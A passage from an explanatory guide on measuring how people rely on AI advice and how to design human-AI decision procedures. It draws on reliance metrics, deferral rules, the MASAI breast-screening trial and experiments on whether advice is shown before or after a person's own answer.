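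| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right after advice | Right after advice, with added friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 | 77 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. The final score of 79 is nine higher than the reviewer's score alone, so the AI helped the reviewer. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the organisation would have got one more case right by using the AI without a reviewer. The reviewer could have scored at most 90 by choosing between the two answers, because both were wrong in ten cases.

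At least three figures for over-reliance are defensible here. The reviewer gave up 6 of 10 right answers after wrong advice, a rate of 60%. The final answers included 16 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, or 80%. This rate is higher because the reviewer had independently made 10 of the same mistakes. A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the 6 overturned answers by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%.

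Of the 22 experiments in their review, ten measured reliance by whether the final answer was right, which gives the 80% figure, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which gives 60%. The 60% figure is more useful for studying how advice changes people's minds, but an organisation that wants to know how many of the AI's errors will get past its reviewers needs the 80% figure.

### When less over-reliance makes decisions worse

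Now suppose the organisation requires the reviewer to write down a reason before accepting the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance rises from 0.40 to 0.70, so the reviewer gives up three right answers instead of six. Over-reliance by that count halves, from 60% to 30%. But the reviewer also accepts good advice less often, so relative AI reliance falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and the score drops from 79 to 77.

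The arithmetic is simple once the 100 cases are sorted:

score = 60 + (20 × relative AI reliance) + (10 × relative self-reliance)

Correct advice contradicts a wrong answer from the reviewer twice as often as wrong advice contradicts a correct one. A gain in self-reliance therefore improves overall accuracy only if it is more than twice as large as the loss in AI reliance. The friction raised self-reliance by 0.30, which added three correct answers, and lowered AI reliance by 0.25, which removed five.

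This assumes that every mistake does equal harm. If giving up a right answer did twice as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one, the friction would be slightly better. A designer should therefore determine how much harm each kind of mistake does before testing anything.

Under-reliance may also be the bigger problem to begin with. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten data sets covering medical images, fake videos, online reviews and other material. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. With the mix of cases in the example, those rates would give a score of about 75, and most of the avoidable mistakes would come from ignoring good advice. Adding friction to such a task would probably make things worse.

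A higher reliance score does not prove that people's judgement has improved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance by whether the final decision was right. Adding explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

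### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

The right remedy depends on whether a person follows the AI at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, gives a way to separate the losses caused by these two errors.

The method starts with two reference scores. The baseline is the higher of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone, which is 80 in the example. The benchmark is the score a perfectly rational decision-maker would get by looking at the case and both answers, then choosing one of the answers. It is at most 90 in the example, so the reviewer could improve on the AI's score by at most ten points.

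The next measure is the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The reviewer followed it in 21 of 30 disagreements before the friction and 13 of 30 after it. The best level is 20 of 30, because the AI was right in 20. The next step is to calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could get by following the AI exactly as often as the reviewer did. With 21 acceptances, the best choice is to accept all 20 right recommendations and one wrong one, for a score of 89. With only 13, the decision-maker must reject seven right recommendations and can score at most 83.

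| | Before | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the reviewer follows the AI | 21 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Best possible score at that level | 89 | 83 |
| Actual score | 79 | 77 |
| Points lost by following the AI at the wrong rate | 1 | 7 |
| Points lost by following it in the wrong cases | 10 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express them as shares of the ten-point gap. Before the friction, the reviewer followed the AI at almost the right rate, even though wrong advice overturned six of ten right answers. Urging more scepticism could have gained at most one point. With the friction, the reviewer's main problem was following the AI too rarely.

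Discrimination loss fell from 10 to 6, but this overstates how much the reviewer's judgement improved. Before the friction, the reviewer followed the AI in 21 disagreements and scored 79, about two points more than the roughly 77 expected from following it in 21 chosen at random. After the friction, the reviewer followed it in 13 and scored 77, just under three points more than the roughly 74 expected from following it in 13 chosen at random.

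The benchmark of 90 may also be too high, because it assumes that something in each case shows which answer is right. If nothing did, the rational choice would be to follow the AI in every disagreement and score 80, and the reviewer's 79 would be close to the best possible. With real data, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by assuming that every case is distinguishable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. If even the upper limit is barely above the AI's score, no procedure for choosing between the two answers will help much. They found such a small gap in an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was consistently better than the people.

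The distinction can change what a designer does next. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test. Adding explanations did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They concluded that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

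The method covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues also accept that a change aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

### When nobody records a first answer

Even when the AI's answer appears as soon as the case opens, an organisation that later learns the right answers can still measure much of a reviewer's reliance. In the example, it would find that the reviewer accepted 75 of 80 right recommendations and 16 of 20 wrong ones. Of the nine overrides, four were right and five were wrong, so the reviewer got one fewer case right than the AI. Right overrides minus wrong overrides is probably the simplest measure of whether a reviewer is improving on the AI.

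The organisation could not calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, because it would not know what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. Among the 16 wrong recommendations the reviewer accepted, it could not tell the six that overturned a right answer from the ten that matched a mistake the reviewer would have made anyway. The difference matters because changing how the advice appears might prevent some of the six errors, but the other ten require a more skilled reviewer or better evidence.

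An unaided control group can partly make up for missing first answers. If similar reviewers without the AI get 10 of those 20 cases right and reviewers with it get 4, the advice has led to about six fewer right answers. Berger and colleagues used control groups this way for data sets that had no first answers. The result is a group average, and it is sound only if the two groups are equally skilled.

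Asking people for a first answer can change how they behave. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first guess, which would make them look less reliant than they are in daily work. Guo and colleagues found some evidence of such an effect in data from an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. People who answered before seeing the advice followed it at a rate closer to the best one than people who saw it immediately. An organisation that plans to show the advice immediately should therefore also test that arrangement, with a control group.

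Reliance on chatbots is harder to measure because users often make their decisions outside the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records show what users say next but largely miss what they believe and later decide. A user who thanks the chatbot and closes the window may have taken its advice or ignored it.

### Estimates and written work

When the answer is a number, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the change in the person's estimate divided by the difference between their first estimate and the AI's. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 35% has a weight of advice of 0.75. This measures how much the AI influenced the person but not whether the influence helped, so the researcher must also compare the first and final estimates with the true value.

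Written work often has no single right answer to check it against. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed measures of appropriate reliance mostly for tasks with fixed answers and have barely explored what should replace them for generative AI.

One substitute is to measure how closely a person's text resembles the AI's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers compared each text with the suggestion in four ways. They also scored texts by people who had not seen the suggestion, since two people's texts about the same story will overlap anyway.

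| What the measure compares | Average without the suggestion | Average with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Words: the share of all distinct words that appear in both texts | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure: words together with their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning: a language model's numerical summary of each text | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment: positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

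A baseline from unaided texts is essential for measuring reliance. People who saw the AI's suggestion scored 0.676 for similarity in meaning, and people who had not seen it scored 0.642, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the baseline, 0.676 could be mistaken for a sign of heavy copying. The other three measures rose, mostly in the task where the AI supplied a complete answer. In the task where it supplied only bullet points, only sentiment increased significantly. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, and the word-overlap result was borderline.

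Welzel and Vincent measured what they call "adoption", not over-reliance. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so a participant who copied one in full would have accepted no errors. They argue that adoption becomes a concern when, for example, writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, when the task is meant to test their own reasoning, or when the result misrepresents their views.

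To measure over-reliance in written work, an organisation would have to check the content. It could list the factual claims and arguments in an AI draft, mark which are wrong, and count how many wrong ones the writer kept and how many right ones the writer removed. Word overlap between the draft and the final text is a poor substitute, because a writer who restates a wrong argument in new words could score low on overlap and still have accepted the error. Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and only 10 mentioned its wording.

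## Anticipating errors and dividing the work

Once an organisation knows how its staff rely on an AI, it can work out where errors are likely to get through. It should also ask whether a person and the AI need to share the decision, since some tasks go better when one of them works alone.

### Listing how errors could get through

In use-related risk analysis, designers of medical devices go through a task step by step and ask what could go wrong, how the user could fail to notice, what harm would follow and what would catch the mistake. The table applies this method to an imaginary program, much like the one in Leipzig, that looks for fractures on children's X-rays.

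| Step | How the AI can fail | How the doctor could miss it | Harm | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program receives the X-rays | It does not analyse one of the views | The doctor takes an image without boxes for a clean result | A fracture goes untreated | A screen that distinguishes "not analysed" from "nothing found" |
| The program looks for fractures | It overlooks a real fracture | The doctor only glances at an unmarked image | A fracture goes untreated | A radiologist who reads the image without seeing the boxes |
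| The program looks for fractures | It marks a healthy growth plate | An unsure doctor defers to the box | The child wears a cast for nothing | An examination of whether the marked spot hurts |
| The program drafts the report | It names the wrong bone | The doctor signs the draft without reading it closely | The next doctor treats the wrong injury | A field where the doctor enters the location before seeing the draft |

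The last column shows where a procedure is weak. If the only entry there is "the doctor notices", the row has no safeguard, because the problem it describes is the doctor's failure to notice.

The designer can then add numbers to the rows. Suppose an AI gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, making 500 errors. If reviewers accept 80% of those errors, 400 get through. Halving either the AI's error rate or the rate at which reviewers accept its errors would reduce that to 200, so the designer can compare the cost of a better model with the cost of a better review.

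Reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones. The AI was right in 9,500 cases, and if reviewers overrule just 2% of these, they add 190 errors to the 400 they missed. The total of 590 is more than the 500 the organisation would have had without reviewers. In this example, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers overrule fewer than about 1% of the AI's right answers. An organisation might still keep the reviewers if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add.

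### Why a second look is not an independent check

In the example above, the AI and the reviewer are both wrong in 400 of 10,000 cases. People often justify human review by multiplying two error rates, which would predict only 100 such cases if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer working alone is wrong 20% of the time.

Part of the gap arises because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, and reviewers working alone would also get 250 of the AI's 500 wrong answers wrong. Those errors would get through even if nobody saw the AI's answers. The other 150 get through because reviewers saw the AI's answers and gave up their own correct ones.

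Both effects appear in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. Among X-rays with the same correct answer, radiologists who had not seen the AI's estimate tended to give higher probabilities where the AI did. Seeing it shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%.

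An organisation that wants an independent opinion therefore has to get one from somebody who has not seen the AI's output, at least for a sample of cases. (The next section covers when to show the advice.) It also helps if the reviewer has information the AI lacks. The AI in this experiment used only the X-ray, and giving radiologists the patient's clinical history made their estimates about 4% more accurate. A reviewer who can examine the patient or telephone the customer has a better chance of catching the AI's mistakes than one who only rechecks the information the AI used.

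### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large attempt to answer this question, and pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment in the review, people classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

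Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In almost all the experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person had the final say. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

The same researchers have since built a review in which AI agents find papers, extract the results and update the findings as new experiments appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the findings as of October 2026, which cover only generative AI and come from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 peer-reviewed papers. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

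| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | October 2026 review | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means the average person with AI outscores about 70% of people working alone. The negative figure means the combination still did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The two reviews share almost no studies, and the earlier one dealt mostly with older kinds of AI, so the pattern has now held across a change in technology.

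The negative result rests on much less evidence than the positive one. Most experiments did not test the AI alone, so the second comparison could use only 171 effect sizes (from 54 experiments) out of 1,955. Leaving out eight unusual experiments weakened the effect to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because chance tends to inflate the score of whichever partner did better in a given experiment.

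Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task had better results on both comparisons. This is the most useful finding for a designer, but the evidence for it is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. The features also overlap, so experiments that divided the work may have done better for some other reason. The 2024 review found no significant association. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis for controlled experiments to test.

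The results also varied so widely that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people working alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. It found no wrong figures in another 30 papers.

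### How people waste good advice

Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an accurate AI can fail to help experts. Their AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

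To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists with a perfectly rational reader. They described each radiologist's final opinion with an equation:

log odds after advice = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A rational reader would count as evidence only what the AI added to their own reading and would give both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* would each be 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. They under-relied on the AI, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own nearly full weight.

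According to the same model, they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%. The AI's estimate is 40%, because of the same shadow. Compared with the 10% base rate, 40% looks like strong evidence. Even if the radiologist gave it only a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, their estimate would rise from 20% to about 28%. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI may have added nothing.

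Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI's advice would not by itself make decision-makers worse off on average, provided they gave their own information full weight. The advice would just help less than it could. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. The researchers estimate that this pushed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the AI's advice made them less accurate.

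Telling radiologists to trust the AI more is therefore risky. It would correct the underweighting, but it would also lead them to give more weight to evidence they had already counted. Telling them what the AI has looked at would probably help more, though these radiologists knew that it used only the X-ray and still made the mistake.

The findings depend on some of the researchers' choices. They defined the correct answer as the pooled opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. They had not registered the equation in advance, and the AI was an image classifier from 2019. Results also varied widely around the averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

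A trial with a chatbot had a similar result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasons for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

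Some of the physicians may have seen the right answers and rejected them, but the published scores don't show whether they did that or failed to ask the right question. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave the model the whole case, while the physicians used the chatbot however they liked. If poor questions were the problem, the remedy would be to feed the case to the model automatically, and urging physicians to trust it would do little. Somebody had also already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, an advantage the model would lack in a clinic.

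### Choosing who decides

An organisation can let the AI decide alone, let the person decide alone, have the person decide with the AI's advice, or choose among these case by case. It can also divide the work within each case between the person and the AI. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports a proposal by the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. In one arrangement, the AI gathers the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. In another, the radiologist reads first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI and the radiologist each take the cases that suit them and handle the rest together. Rajpurkar expects hospitals to switch between arrangements, for example using one for overnight shifts and another for teaching. He and Topol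 argue for these arrangements but do not test them, and Rajpurkar is a co-founder of a radiology AI company.

For the choice between cases, researchers use a deferral rule, which decides when the AI should hand a case to a person. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the cost of each option from the AI's estimate:

cost = (harm of one missed diagnosis × expected loss) + cost of the person's time

The expected loss measures both kinds of mistake in units of missed diagnoses. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm typically counts as half a missed diagnosis. The rule selects the option with the lowest expected loss.

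The next table shows two invented cases, in which a missed diagnosis does $1,000 of harm and a radiologist's time costs $10. When the AI is confident that the patient is healthy, the expected loss is 0.020 for the AI alone, 0.015 for the radiologist alone and 0.013 for the radiologist with the AI. When the AI is unsure, the losses are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.23.

| Who decides | AI confident: harm + time | AI unsure: harm + time |
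|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $20 + $0 = **$20** | $300 + $0 = $300 |
| Radiologist alone | $15 + $10 = $25 | $200 + $10 = **$210** |
| Radiologist with the AI | $13 + $10 = $23 | $230 + $10 = $240 |

In the confident case, the radiologist would make slightly better decisions than the AI, but the improvement would not cover the cost of the radiologist's time. At $10 a reading and $1,000 a miss, a radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of at least one missed diagnosis in every 100 readings to justify that cost. If a miss did $10,000 of harm, the confident case would go to the radiologist with the AI, because the expected cost would be $140, compared with $200 for the AI alone. To use the rule, an organisation therefore has to state how bad it thinks an error is, which it may prefer not to do.

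The rule also needs data that many organisations lack. To learn how often each option goes wrong for each type of case, they have to test the person with the AI, the person alone and the AI alone. Once the AI decides some cases alone, nobody sees its confident mistakes. People should keep reading a random sample of those cases, or the organisation will not learn if the AI gets worse.

### Routing chest X-rays

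Agarwal and colleagues applied the rule to airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and set the cost of a reading at $10, roughly what they paid. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about half. In most of those, the radiologist should not see the AI's estimate. A perfectly rational radiologist would nearly always benefit from seeing it, so the advice to hide it is based on the mistakes people make when they use it, and better training could change that advice.

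The calculation covers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read cases as they did in the experiment. But radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy cases may start to expect disease in every case they receive. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

In a second analysis of the same experiment, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) chose whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should decide on each X-ray. They trained a model on 259 of the X-rays to predict how well each option would do on each image. A router then picked the option with the best predicted score after subtracting a penalty for the radiologist's time. The penalty could be changed without retraining the model, which would be useful to a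 hospital whose radiologists are busier on some days than on others.

The table gives the results on the other 65 X-rays, with the charge subtracted from every score. A score of 1 would mean that the reported probabilities were perfect. The last column takes the score radiologists with the AI achieved across all the test cases and subtracts the charge.

| Condition | Charge for a radiologist | Cases sent to a radiologist | Router | AI alone | Radiologist with the AI, every case |
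|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0 | 93.8% | 0.795 | 0.697 | 0.771 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.02 | 53.8% | 0.763 | 0.697 | 0.751 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.05 | 7.7% | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.721 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.671 |
| Abnormal heart or central chest | 0 | 78.5% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| Abnormal heart or central chest | 0.02 | 1.5% | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.723 |
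| Abnormal heart or central chest | 0.05 | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.693 |
| Abnormal heart or central chest | 0.10 | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.643 |

In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the router matched or beat the best single option for both conditions together at every charge. But a hospital could do nearly as well with a much simpler rule: let the AI handle abnormalities of the heart and central chest, and have a radiologist with the AI check for airspace opacity unless radiologists' time is very expensive. For the heart and central chest, the router never beat the AI alone, even at a charge of zero, when it sent most cases to radiologists. For airspace opacity, it beat the simple rule by 0.024 at a charge of zero and by 0.012 at 0.02, but was worse by 0.005 at 0.05.

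The simple rule benefits from hindsight here, and 65 X-rays are too few to settle differences this small. Still, a designer should try dividing the work by type of case before building a system to route each case individually, because staff can understand and check a rule based on case type.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard or to a procedure in which an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

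The AI thus determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but a radiologist read every one. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. It found 338 cancers, while the standard procedure found 262, and the rates of false alarms were almost the same.

Screening can detect tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI procedure and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no worse, and it did. With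 the AI, screening caught 80.5% of all cancers found at or between screenings, compared with 73.8% without it.

These results are relevant to omission errors. A radiologist who sees a low score and no marks has reason to look less carefully, and for most women in the AI group, no second radiologist would have caught a cancer that the first one missed. If such misses had been common enough to outweigh the AI's benefits, interval cancers would have risen. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because of a low score, with these misses offset in the overall figure by other cancers they found because of a high score.

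MASAI tested the procedure as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of dividing the readings from those of the scores and marks. It also had no group in which the AI cleared low-risk mammograms by itself. The trial used one AI product in one national programme and compared the procedure with reading by two radiologists. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to save and would need its own trial.

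## Choosing when the person sees the advice

When a person and an AI share a case, the designer has to decide at what point the person sees the AI's answer. A hospital with a program that looks for fractures on X-rays could use any of five protocols:

- **Advice at once (AI-first).** The doctor opens the X-ray with the program's boxes already on it, considers both together and gives one answer.
- **Advice after a first answer (human-first).** The doctor reads the plain X-ray and records a diagnosis. The boxes then appear, and the doctor keeps or changes the diagnosis.
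- **Advice on request.** The doctor reads the plain X-ray and can either press a button to see the boxes or answer without them.
- **Advice after a delay.** The doctor sees the plain X-ray immediately and the boxes half a minute later, without having to record anything in between.
- **Hidden advice.** The doctor reads the plain X-ray and gives an answer, which the software compares with the program's. If they match, the answer stands. If they differ, a second doctor, who has seen neither answer, reads the X-ray and decides.

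The human-first, on-request and delayed protocols are cognitive forcing functions, features of an interface or procedure that make the user think before accepting advice. Medicine already had others, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether forcing functions reduce over-reliance. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

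Some people worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how well its flavour matched. The rest saw the same suggestion and explanation only after one of three forcing functions: giving their own answer, pressing a button, or waiting 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Most of the comparisons pool the three forcing functions.

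| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice and explanation with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48% on the choice of ingredient, but only from 30% to 26% on the complete answer, which includes the replacement. The smaller drop could be due to chance. People who got wrong advice through a forcing function also did much worse than people with no AI, who picked the right ingredient for 49% of the same meals.

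The forcing functions did not improve overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing function. Forcing functions therefore lowered accuracy by about five points on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right and raised it by 19 points on the rest, where the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so designers have no reason to prefer one based on this experiment.

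People resisted wrong advice best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers must trade effectiveness against acceptability. Their evidence is mostly a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may catch more of its errors. Average ratings were only slightly lower with a forcing function than with immediate advice. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 rather than 3.78, and their trust at 3.72 rather than 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing functions significantly more complex.

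The benefit may also have been uneven. The researchers split the participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Over-reliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among people who scored high and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing functions may widen the gap between the two groups, since the high scorers already did better at the task.

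That conclusion is tentative, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the groups responded differently. The share who picked the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. High scorers trusted and liked the forcing functions less than immediate advice, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed.

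### What experts do after giving a first answer

*Who Goes First?* tested the order of advice on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with advice from a program the company was considering using. Eleven worked AI-first and eight human-first.

When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and the human-first radiologists 65%. The program flagged any finding that it rated at least 60% likely, so the researchers could estimate the flag's effect by comparing findings just below and just above that cut-off. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above it. Human-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. The dogs on either side of the cut-off probably differed little, so the flag probably caused much of each increase.

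Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, those who saw the advice first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, and those who answered first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Across all findings the AI was right 94% of the time, so the group that saw the advice first was slightly more accurate, at 91% against 90%, though the study was too small to confirm a difference of that size.

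The human-first radiologists made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and about 5% of the provisional diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Both groups averaged about three minutes per X-ray, although the researchers had expected the human-first order to slow people down. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

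The order made little difference for findings that need immediate care. The AI-first group reported 67% of those the AI flagged, and the human-first group reported 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake could have killed the animal, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

People who answer before seeing AI advice may still change their answers afterward. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either read a recommendation from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then revise. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians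 who saw one actor and from 63% to 80% among those who saw another.

Only 12% of the doctors had initially answered the first question, about how urgently to refer the patient, correctly, so most had an answer to correct. GPT-4's prose may also have been more persuasive than the radiologists' flags. The trial shows that doctors will revise a first answer, but it used one patient's case and had no AI-first group, so it doesn't show that human-first is the better order.

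### Two experiments in which AI-first was more accurate

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice before answering (AI-first) than when they gave a first answer before seeing it (human-first). Twelve radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist read half the scans in each order. In a separate experiment, 44 cardiology doctors read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned 23 doctors to AI-first and 21 to human-first. The "alone" column shows the answers that doctors in the human-first order gave before seeing the advice.

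| Task and readers | Alone | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less specialised | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee MRI, more specialised | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee MRI with heat maps, less specialised | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI with heat maps, more specialised | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

The researchers report a significant advantage for AI-first in both tasks, but for the knee scans it came entirely from readings in which the AI also displayed a heat map of the areas behind its answer. Without heat maps, human-first readers did as well as AI-first readers or better. The knee results are therefore better evidence about combining late advice with heat maps than about order alone.

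The ECG results are much stronger, with gaps of 20 points for novices and 14 for experts. Novices in the AI-first group scored 83% with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Even if they accepted all the right advice, they must have got at least 43% of the other ECGs right, which is about what novices managed alone. They apparently got nearly all the benefit of the AI's right advice and lost little to its mistakes. The human-first novices scored below the AI, so they must have kept many wrong first answers after seeing the right one. However, the experiment used only 20 ECGs, and the AI's advice was right on the first five.

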